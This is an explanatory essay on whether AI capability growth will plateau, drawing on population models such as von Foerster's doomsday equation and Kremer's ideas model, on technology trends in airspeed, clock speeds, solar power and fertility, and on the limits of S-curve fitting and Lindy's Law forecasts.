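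Something similar happens if a population grows in separate steps, such as one generation a year. ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) gives the rule as xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), where x is the population as a fraction of a maximum and r sets how fast it grows. The ecologist Robert May made this rule famous in 1976. If r is 2.5, the population settles at 0.6. If r is 3.2, it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. If r is 3.9, it fluctuates between 0 and 1 without ever repeating.

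The reindeer of St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, are a well-known case of a population that overshot. The US Coast Guard released 29 of them there in 1944. The island had no wolves and plenty of lichen, which reindeer eat in winter. The biologist David Klein counted about 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963, so the herd had grown by an average of roughly 32% a year since 1944. Most of them died in the severe winter that followed. In 1966 Klein found 42, only one of them male, and the herd later died out.

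Delay was part of the problem, but the reindeer had also reduced the number of animals the land could support. Lichen grows back very slowly, and they had eaten it faster than it could recover. A logistic forecast would have been right that growth had to stop, but it would have wrongly predicted a stable herd.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

People have raised the limit on their population. Yule pointed out that a population whose percentage growth rate keeps rising can't be following a single logistic curve, and by 1960 the world population's rate had been rising for centuries.

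That year Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published the equation behind the "doomsday" date of 13 November 2026. They accepted that crowding limits fruit flies in a bottle, but argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let growth per person rise with population size, and fitted the relationship to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. Growth per person rose almost exactly in proportion to population, which makes the feedback exponent p about 2.01.

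The resulting hyperbola puts world population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, so population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The formula matched population estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The best fit put doomsday in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. The team calculated that someone in Napoleon's time could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

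The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the equation's record in October 2026 and found that it consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the actual population began to fall below the equation's prediction only around 1993. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number. On November 13, 2026, when it predicted an infinite population, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

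The trend behind the forecast had ended much earlier. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right, because the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The forecast of total population stayed accurate for about thirty years after that peak. Conventional projections had been too low for most of that time, and anyone comparing the two methods by their totals in 1985 would have preferred von Foerster's, even though it was about to fail.

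### How people raised the ceiling

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the hyperbola. His model keeps Malthus's assumption that population grows until people have only just enough to live on. The number of people who can live at that level depends on technology. But people also have ideas, and once someone has had an idea, everyone can use it. Kremer assumed that with twice as many people, technology improves at twice the percentage rate. In a simplified form, with T for technology:

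N = cT

(1/T) dT/dt = gN

Here c is the number of people that each unit of technology can support, and g is how much each person adds to the growth rate of technology. Because N is always proportional to T, both grow at the same percentage rate, which is gN. The population therefore follows

dN/dt = gN²

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, very close to the value von Foerster's team found. In this model the population is always at its ceiling, but growth still accelerates because people keep raising the ceiling.

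Kremer used a natural experiment to test whether more people produce more ideas. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa (the Old World). If the idea is right, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the model, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

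The long-run data are less clear than the doomsday paper suggests. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential and very slow at first, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. *Footprints to singularity* explains the acceleration through falling death rates and fits a curve that never becomes infinite but comes within 10% of all the figures from 1700 to 1987. A hyperbola fits the data too, so Feller's objection applies to accelerating curves as well as to S-curves. Growth was faster than exponential over this period, but the fits alone don't show that the feedback exponent was above 1 or that Kremer's explanation is correct.

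### What ended the acceleration

Von Foerster and his students had expected technology to keep up with the demand for food. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions would starve over the next two decades. There were terrible famines, but they are not why world population growth slowed.

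Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that advances in medicine, hygiene and food production allowed more children to survive, and that couples chose smaller families as child mortality fell. Contraception and the move to cities also helped lower birth rates. In some countries, above all China, governments put heavy pressure on couples to have fewer children. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

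The doomsday paper had recommended roughly this outcome. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, that would halve the birth rate, and it mentioned a proposal to tax families with more than two children heavily. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no worldwide authority ever controlled it.

The first of Kremer's simplified equations, N = cT, stopped holding. Technology kept improving and the Earth could support more people, but richer families did not have more children. Kremer's full model allows for this, because its population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones.

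Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook a temporary stage of history for a lasting law. An observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have made a similar mistake and expected today's population by the year 1000. As a joke, Birchenall also extended Japan's current rate of population decline to the whole world and found that the last person would disappear on 5 May 3108.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI

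Over a short enough period, AI systems are much like Gause's *Paramecium*. They share a fixed stock of chips and electricity, so each additional copy leaves less for the others. Unlike *Paramecium*, which cannot enlarge its test tube, human or AI researchers can raise some of their limits. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more copies, and better chips or new power stations allow still more. Some of these improvements take much longer than others, and some physical limits, such as the speed of light, are fixed.

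A movable ceiling doesn't guarantee accelerating growth. Suppose N is the number of AI researchers and, as in Kremer's model, the level of technology T determines how many can run, so N = cT. If each researcher raises the percentage growth rate of technology by the same amount, growth is hyperbolic. If each researcher instead adds the same absolute amount of technology per year (dT/dt = gN), growth is exponential. If improvements also get harder in proportion to the level of technology already reached (dT/dt = gN/T), growth is linear. The ceiling rises in all three cases, but how fast it rises depends on how much each researcher contributes. For AI, that contribution has to be measured, because we can't get it from test-tube populations or the history of world population.

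The reason human population growth slowed may not apply to AI either. Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* describes the slowdown as a break in a feedback loop. More people had led to more ideas and more wealth, but wealth then stopped leading to more people, and so to more researchers. AI could repair the loop, because money can buy more AIs that do research, and their number doesn't depend on how many children people want.

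An intelligence explosion depends on companies continuing to spend and on governments allowing them to. Chalmers thought that a decision not to continue was a likelier obstacle than a shortage of resources, and people's choices did slow world population growth before resources did. But parents had their own reasons to want smaller families, and no one had to coordinate them. An AI company that expects its rivals to keep going has a strong reason not to stop first.

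## When did technological growth level off, and when did it continue?

People who expect AI progress to level off can cite aircraft speeds, which rose for about sixty years and then stopped rising, while their opponents can cite solar power, which kept growing for years after official projections had it slowing down. The implications for AI depend on why aircraft stopped getting faster and why the solar projections were wrong.

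### Why one design runs out of room

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized the S-curve among managers in his 1986 book *Innovation*. At first, engineers working on a new design spend much of their effort getting it to work. Once they understand it, they find many easy improvements, and performance rises quickly. Later, only difficult improvements remain, and performance slowly approaches the design's physical limit.

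Foster plotted performance against effort, not time. On a chart against time, a technology's performance also flattens if companies stop paying for improvements, even when physics would allow many more, so the chart alone doesn't show whether the technology reached a physical limit or lost its funding.

A new design with a higher limit can start the climb again. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, write the combined progress of several technologies as a sum of logistic curves:

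L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / [1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)]

Here a₀ is the starting level, aᵢ is how much technology i eventually adds, mᵢ is the date of its inflection point, and wᵢ sets how long its rise takes.

Such a sum can grow exponentially for as long as new technologies keep coming. Suppose each one adds ten times as much as the one before, arrives 20 years later and takes equally long to rise. The total then grows about tenfold every 20 years, doubling roughly every six. If the gaps between technologies get shorter, growth is faster than exponential. If each technology adds only as much as the last, growth is linear. If no successor arrives, the total levels off at about 1.1 times what the last technology adds.

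### Airspeed

The official airspeed record rose through two main types of engine, the piston engine with a propeller and the turbojet.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 3,332 |
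| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet | 3,530 |

The air speed record doubled about every nine years between 1906 and 1965. It then rose by 6% between 1965 and 1976 and has not risen since. If it had kept doubling at the earlier pace, it would now be over 300,000 km/h, more than seven times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

Propeller aircraft stopped getting much faster because propellers lose efficiency when their blade tips approach the speed of sound. A blade tip moves forward with the aircraft while also circling. At 755 km/h, or 210 metres a second, a tip circling at 270 metres a second moves through the air at about 342 metres a second, which is roughly the speed of sound. Shock waves then form on the blade and drag rises steeply. In 2017 a modified wartime fighter reached about 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the 1939 record. By then engineers had long since switched to jets,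 the first of which flew four months after the Messerschmitt set that record.

Jets ran into a different problem, heat. When a fast aircraft brings high-altitude air to a stop, the air heats to about 217 × (1 + 0.2M²) kelvin, where M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. That is 117 °C at twice the speed of sound and about 420 °C at the record speed of the SR-71, whose engines could take in air no hotter than 427 °C.

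Aircraft with other engines have flown faster than the SR-71. The rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A, which had a type of ramjet, reached nearly ten times the speed of sound in 2004. Ramjets use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the last stage of the record to ramjets and says they reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. But FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the official entry for the 1976 record, lists the SR-71's engines as turbojets, although at top speed they worked partly like ramjets.

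So although physics limited how fast turbojets could fly, speed records stopped rising for economic reasons. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's spying, and the US Air Force retired it in the 1990s. Airlines had little use for such speeds either. Supersonic flight burns a lot of fuel and makes a loud boom, and the United States banned it for civil aircraft over land in 1973. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and airliners today cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

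### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. Intel's first processor, in 1971, ran at 740,000 steps a second, and by late 2004 the company sold one that ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz), which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 GHz. If the old trend had continued, it would have run at over 600 GHz.

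In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how engineers could make chips faster without making them hotter. A transistor's switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers divide the voltage and every dimension of the transistor by s, C falls by a factor of s and V² by a factor of s². They can then multiply f by s, and each transistor still uses s² times less power. Since s² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat per unit area stays the same.

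This is called Dennard scaling, and it broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it switches on. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as Dennard described, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of s², which is a doubling in a typical chip generation. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor.

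Clock speeds leveled off for physical reasons, but economics influenced where they settled. Enthusiasts have pushed chips past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, which almost no one else would pay for. It was cheaper to put more processing units on each chip. Nvidia's H100, used to train many of the language models of 2023 and 2024, runs at about half the clock speed of Intel's 2004 processor but has nearly 17,000 small processing units. Computers kept improving after 2004, though someone who correctly predicted the end of rising clock speeds could have expected that improvement to stop.

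### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects every year how much solar capacity the world will add. In 2018, its main scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025, the agency expected the world to add almost 600 GW that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

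The IEA had been making this mistake for years. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted its successive projections against what happened. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected flat additions from there.

pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes a critic's summary of the IEA's defence, which is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario assumed that governments would do only what they had already announced, which excuses some of the error in its solar projections. But a review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine also covered, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were much too low. So the problem was more specific than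 a general failure to foresee government policy.

One likely reason is that the IEA underestimated a feedback loop. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total number produced, and lower prices lead to more sales. The market was also far from full, since solar produced only about 2% of the world's electricity in 2018, so there was no obvious limit that would make growth level off as the IEA projected.

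The IEA's 2025 outlook again projects roughly level solar additions, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The forecast may be right this time, because solar is now much larger and grids have trouble absorbing it. But anyone who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, so a correct forecast now would be weak evidence for the method.

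### Falling birth rates

United Nations demographers made a similar mistake about a downward trend. The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares the rates in several countries with UN projections from 2010 to 2019. South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 to 0.91 over that period and Finland's from 1.86 to 1.36, while the UN kept expecting an early recovery. India's fell smoothly, while the UN kept expecting the decline to slow.

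South Korea's own statistics office also overestimated the fertility rate at first. Its projections for 2010 to 2060 put the 2022 rate at 1.37, or 1.00 in the pessimistic version, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The actual figure was 0.78. In 2021 the office expected a low of 0.70 in 2024, but in December 2023 it revised this to 0.65 in 2025, according to The Japan Times (2023).

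The rate had in fact just reached its low of 0.72 in 2023. It rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to KIHASA, a South Korean research institute. After years of predicting the upturn too early, the office had nearly got the date right, but it moved its forecast later just as the upturn began. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) calls the rise a possible turning point. KIHASA notes that the rise partly reflects more women in their early thirties and perhaps marriages delayed by the pandemic, so it may not last.

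The UN's overall record is much better than its record for these countries. Do the Math chose most of them because their fertility had fallen furthest, and projections for such countries are especially likely to look too high. The Overpopulation Project, a campaign group, reports the opposite error in *The imaginary world of Earth4All’s low population projections*, which says the UN expected birth rates in high-fertility countries to fall faster than they did. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most UN projections of world population since 1968 were within 1% to 2% of the latest estimates, partly because regional errors cancelled out.

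That may be changing, as the errors now seem to be mostly in one direction. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. In recent data, 37 countries had 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. The economists also estimated long-term trends for 236 countries and territories. The trend was negative in 219 of them and had not levelled off in any of those. Their data end in 2023, just before South Korea's rate began to rise.

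### The growth of science

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price argued that science was about to level off. It had doubled every 10 to 15 years, depending on what he counted, for about three centuries. He thought that at that pace it would grow another hundredfold in less than a century, which would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". Growth therefore had to become logistic, and he thought science was already near the middle of its curve.

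A quantity at the midpoint of a logistic curve can at most double from there. Scientific publishing has grown far more than that. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz found in 2021 that the number of publications had grown by an average of 4.1% a year over the history of modern science, and faster since the Second World War than before it. Even at the average rate, yearly output would have risen almost elevenfold between 1963 and 2022. The US National Science Foundation counted 3.3 million science and engineering articles in 2022.

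Price was right that scientists can't outnumber people, but the world was still far from that limit in 2018, when UNESCO counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers, about one for every 860 people. He had a good argument that growth must stop eventually, but much weaker evidence that it was about to. Growth in the number of papers also doesn't prove that science has progressed at the same rate, because paper counts don't measure how much each paper adds to knowledge.

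### Kurzweil's cascade

Price knew that a new growth curve could start where an old one ended. One of his examples was the particle accelerator. The energy of each type levelled off, but physicists kept inventing new types, and for decades the record energy rose roughly exponentially. Progress later slowed, partly because the machines had become expensive. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been the world's most powerful accelerator, after its cost had risen to about $11 billion.

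Ray Kurzweil's forecasts depend on such successions continuing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he traced computing since 1900 through five methods, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of computing $1,000 could buy grew throughout, and its percentage growth rate rose. Kurzweil argued that the pressure to replace a method increases as it nears its limits.

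Nothing guarantees that someone will find a new method when an old one reaches its limits. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who argued against Kurzweil in 2011, said that laws of technological growth "will work until they don't". Demand can also fade, as it did in aviation, where engineers had faster engines available but few customers wanted them. In computing, by contrast, demand kept growing, and the next method usually existed before anyone needed it. Physicists at Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, when electronic computers still used vacuum tubes, and in 2004 shops were already selling highly parallel graphics chips for video games. A forecaster can therefore at least check whether a successor already works on a small scale.

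Jin and colleagues apply their sum of S-curves to AI and reach the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. In their model, the current wave of AI grew fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040, unless there is a fundamental innovation. But they fitted the model mainly to the cumulative number of notable AI systems and checked it against counts of research papers, among other data. Both counts measure activity rather than capability. The forecast also assumes that no fundamental innovation will start another S-curve, but whether one will is the question in dispute.

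### Engineers and their own limits

In 1992, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School used the history of computer disk drives to test whether engineers know when the technology they work on is close to its limit. Drives read and write data with a small magnetic head, which manufacturers originally made by grinding a ceramic called ferrite. They could grind it only so finely, so engineers expected ferrite heads to reach a limit, and several companies developed thin-film heads using methods from chip production.

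The companies disagreed about how far ferrite heads could be improved. IBM began using thin-film heads in 1979, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite and got far more performance from it than IBM had. Christensen found that the S-curves flattened at different levels in different companies. He suggested that forecasting a technology's exhaustion could itself cause progress to stall, because a company that believes the forecast moves its engineers elsewhere. Companies that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old components.

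In a companion paper he looked at new designs for whole drives. Smaller drives at first held less data than mainframe users wanted, but makers of smaller computers bought them. Anyone who compared drives only by total capacity would have thought the smaller ones inferior and could easily have missed the start of the next curve.

### Choosing a comparison for AI

Either side can easily find a technology that supports it, because people remember the striking cases. Solar power and South Korean births are famous among forecasters because the projections were so wrong. Few people circulate charts of the IEA's accurate projections of energy demand or the UN's accurate projections of world population. Similarly, Concorde, an example of growth that stopped, comes to mind more readily than the many products that have kept getting a little cheaper.

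A better approach is to start from a large set of technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond began with cost histories for 66 technologies but kept only the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, since they wanted to study technologies that were improving. Even the full set leaves out inventions that failed before anyone kept records. Such data can help us estimate how far a trend might stray from its past rate, but not what fraction of all promising technologies level off early.

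The right comparison also depends on what is being forecast. Any single method of training AI is more like clock speed, because its gains can run out while progress continues by other means. Overall AI capability is more like the amount of computing a dollar buys, which engineers can improve in many ways. To argue from these cases that capability will soon level off, a critic would need to show that the other ways of improving it are running out too, or that companies will stop paying for them.

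None of these cases involves a technology that does most of the research on its own successor. Computer chips come closest, since engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. That feedback did not keep clock speeds rising once heat became the limit, but the software only helped human engineers with part of the work.

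## Can the turning point of an S-curve be predicted before it arrives?

The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. In the logistic equation, the ceiling K appears only in the factor (1 − A/K), which is close to 1 while A is much smaller than K, whether K is a thousand or a million. So forecasters who can't decide which past technology AI resembles can't learn much about its ceiling by looking for signs of a slowdown in early AI data.

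### How long a ceiling stays hidden

Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with a growth rate k of 1 per year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 129 | 146 | 11.6% |
| 6 | 288 | 388 | 25.8% |
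| 7 | 523 | 988 | 47.1% |

The gap reaches 5% after 4.1 years, when the lower curve is at 57, or about 6% of its ceiling. Until then, you can't tell from a measurement that may be 5% off which curve the growth is following. The lower curve's inflection point comes at 6.9 years, so a forecaster seems to get almost three years' warning.

In practice the warning is shorter, because the forecaster has to estimate the starting value and the growth rate from the same data. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 10,000, a starting value of 1.05 and a growth rate k of 0.964 stays within 5% of the lower curve for the first five and a half years. By then the lower curve has reached almost a fifth of its ceiling, and its inflection point is less than a year and a half away.

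Hyperbolic growth leaves far less time to see the turning point coming. On the capped hyperbola dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K), with the same start and the same two ceilings, the curves first differ by 5% after 0.95 years, and the lower one passes its inflection point about 20 days later. So if self-improvement did make AI progress hyperbolic, forecasters would get hardly any warning of the turning point from capability data.

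More measurements help if their errors are independent. The average of a hundred such measurements, each typically 5% off, is typically only 0.5% off. Shared errors don't cancel out. If AI companies gradually get better at preparing their models for a benchmark, for example, scores will rise faster than ability, and running the benchmark again won't reveal the gap. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, mentions correlated errors in a forum post, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, but decides they aren't the main difficulty. Even with perfect data, the forecaster doesn't know what form the slowdown will take.

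Armstrong drew five curves that nearly coincide early on but soon spread far apart because they follow different rules. One is the logistic, one slows less than the logistic at first, one slows more, one grows exponentially until it suddenly starts to slow, and one never slows. Similarly, if the first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts who differ from everyone else, their purchases are little help in predicting how many other people will buy it.

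Armstrong's post led to a paper, *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), which includes an extreme example:

dA/dt = kA × min(1, 2 − 2A/K)

Here growth is exactly exponential until A reaches half the ceiling, K, and then slows. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point contain no information about K. The paper also simulates two outbreaks of a disease, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two simulations, but the case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Anyone forecasting from the first 18 days of case counts should have made the same forecast for both outbreaks.

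### Fits made before the inflection point

Sandberg and colleagues drew on past forecasts as well as simulations. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters went on predicting an imminent world peak for decades while production kept rising. In July 2020, Peipei Wang and colleagues used a logistic model to predict that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in total. Just over a year later there had already been at least ten times that many cases.

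In one simulated outbreak, Sandberg and colleagues fitted a new logistic curve at successive dates, using only the cases up to each date. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. They found that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. These are the same mistake, because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling.

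Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American population, Theodore Modis fitted one to the history of life and technology, and Jin and colleagues fitted one to AI. All three fits put the inflection point close to the year they were published. Some of these dates could still be right, but a logistic fit would tend to give a date near the present even if the true inflection point were far in the future.

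In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis reports having fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years, and says that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

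That was within the error he expected from his study with Alain Debecker, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), which reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%.

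This rule of thumb is hard to use for forecasting. Half of the range means everything up to the inflection point, so a forecaster can't tell whether the data extend that far without already knowing the ceiling. The rule also requires the true curve to be logistic. Pearl and Reed's data appeared to come close to meeting the other conditions, but the rule would have put the American ceiling at no more than 237 million, and the population passed that before 2000.

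Sandberg and colleagues' simplest advice is not to forecast from sigmoid fits. They recommend that people who have to forecast anyway use as much knowledge of the underlying process as possible. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are. If each case would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, infections start to decline once two thirds of the population is immune. An epidemiologist can work this out before growth slows, although early estimates of how fast a new disease spreads are unreliable.

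A simulation tested how much knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling. Each of its 500 trials used five noisy measurements, all taken before the inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Knowing the growth rate probably helps, but this test doesn't show by how much. The method started from the assumption that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is already 1, so the estimates could average close to 1 even if the measurements added little information. The individual estimates were also more spread out when the growth rate was known.

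If nothing is known about the ceiling, the paper suggests treating an early estimate of it as a lower bound. But if growth slows sharply while the quantity is still small, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound. So for AI, a logistic fit with a low ceiling is poor evidence that the ceiling is low, unless the critic can also explain what will slow growth and when.

### Forecasting from age alone

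In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. But he thinks AI forecasters understand only part of that process. They know how much data centers cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why AI improves so regularly with more computing power. For people who know nothing about the process, he proposes Lindy's Law as a default: they should expect a trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

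His example is a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to have arrived in the last hour of a gap of more than 100,000 years. If it was 10 minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

Alexander applies the rule to AI by dating the current era of progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. He gives a 22% chance that it will end within another two years. To derive this, suppose that an observer comes across a trend at a random point in its life. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of this is 2/9, or 22%. In general, the chance that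 a trend of age T ends within the next s years is

s/(T + s)

The median forecast is that a trend lasts another T years, or until 2033 for Alexander's trend. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a substantial chance of very long durations.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same kind of forecast about the Berlin Wall, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. When the wall was eight years old, Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. But the forecast covered a wide range, so its success is weak evidence for the method. Gott's usual 95% range is wider, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age. For a seven-year-old AI trend, that is about two months to 273 more years.

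The forecast also depends heavily on when the trend began. Astral Codex Ten's follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmarks in language model development going back to the 1950s. The table applies the rule as of May 2026 to several possible starting points, including some from that list.

| Starting point | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
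| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 | 3% | 2085 |
| Deep learning's success in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
| The transformer, the design behind language models, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| Alexander's starting date, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| Popular chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 33% | 2030 |
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | 1.7 | 54% | Early 2028 |

These figures are compatible because they describe different trends. Neural networks could keep improving for decades after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stop producing rapid gains. But the rule provides no reason to prefer one starting date over the other, so a critic who expects a plateau soon can count from late 2024, while someone who expects progress to continue can count from 2012.

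A trend can also end by speeding up. According to Alexander, the rule estimates how long until a trend changes shape, and the trend that began in 2024 replaced a slower one. Someone who accepts the 54% in the last row still has to divide it between a slowdown and another acceleration.

### When age is a bad guide

Caves (2008) argues that the usual derivation of Gott's rule is wrong. Half of all trends now in progress are in the first half of their lives, but once a forecaster knows a particular trend's age, the forecast should depend on how long trends of that kind usually last. In 1999 Caves found six dogs in his department that were more than ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one, but Gott declined. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs were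 dead, so he would have won every bet.

Caves allows that the rule works in one case, when the forecaster's prior probability density for the trend's total lifetime T, before learning its age, is proportional to 1/T². This prior describes someone who has no idea whether the trend will last for days or for centuries, and nobody is that uncertain about how long a dog will live.

Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a reason why someone might reasonably hold a view like this about other things. Suppose a trend has a constant but unknown rate, h, of ending. The longer it survives, the more likely it is that h is low. If all values of h are equally plausible at the outset, the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least s more years is

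∫e^(−h(T+s))dh / ∫e^(−hT)dh = T/(T + s)

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. This is the rule that Alexander uses, and it doesn't require the observer to have arrived at a random moment. Ord finds that things with longer pasts can have longer expected futures even if their risk of ending rises over time, as long as there is enough uncertainty about how high the risk is. For an elderly dog there is too little uncertainty.

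Forecasters know less about AI than about the dogs, but they aren't completely ignorant. They can estimate how long it takes to build power stations and how many more times companies can double their spending. Alexander says that people who know such things should use them, and he is unsure what his assumption about the distribution of lifetimes means for AI. So the 22% is best read as a rough starting point that a good estimate of the actual limits should replace.

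The rule's median forecast, that a trend is halfway through its life, also doesn't imply that AI capability is halfway to its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so halfway up is in a sense the least likely position.

Alexander's demand that people who predict a plateau explain their reasoning is more useful than his number. If they claim to understand the process, he wants to see their model. He asks whether they have estimated the growth of data centers and the pace of algorithmic progress, and whether they can say where existing models such as the AI Futures Project's go wrong. If they are treating AI as a black box, he asks why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives several examples of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, including the solar and birth-rate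 projections and a Wharton team's fit to AI data. But people who predict an intelligence explosion should give the same explanation, because they also expect the trend to change.

### How recent AI forecasts turned out

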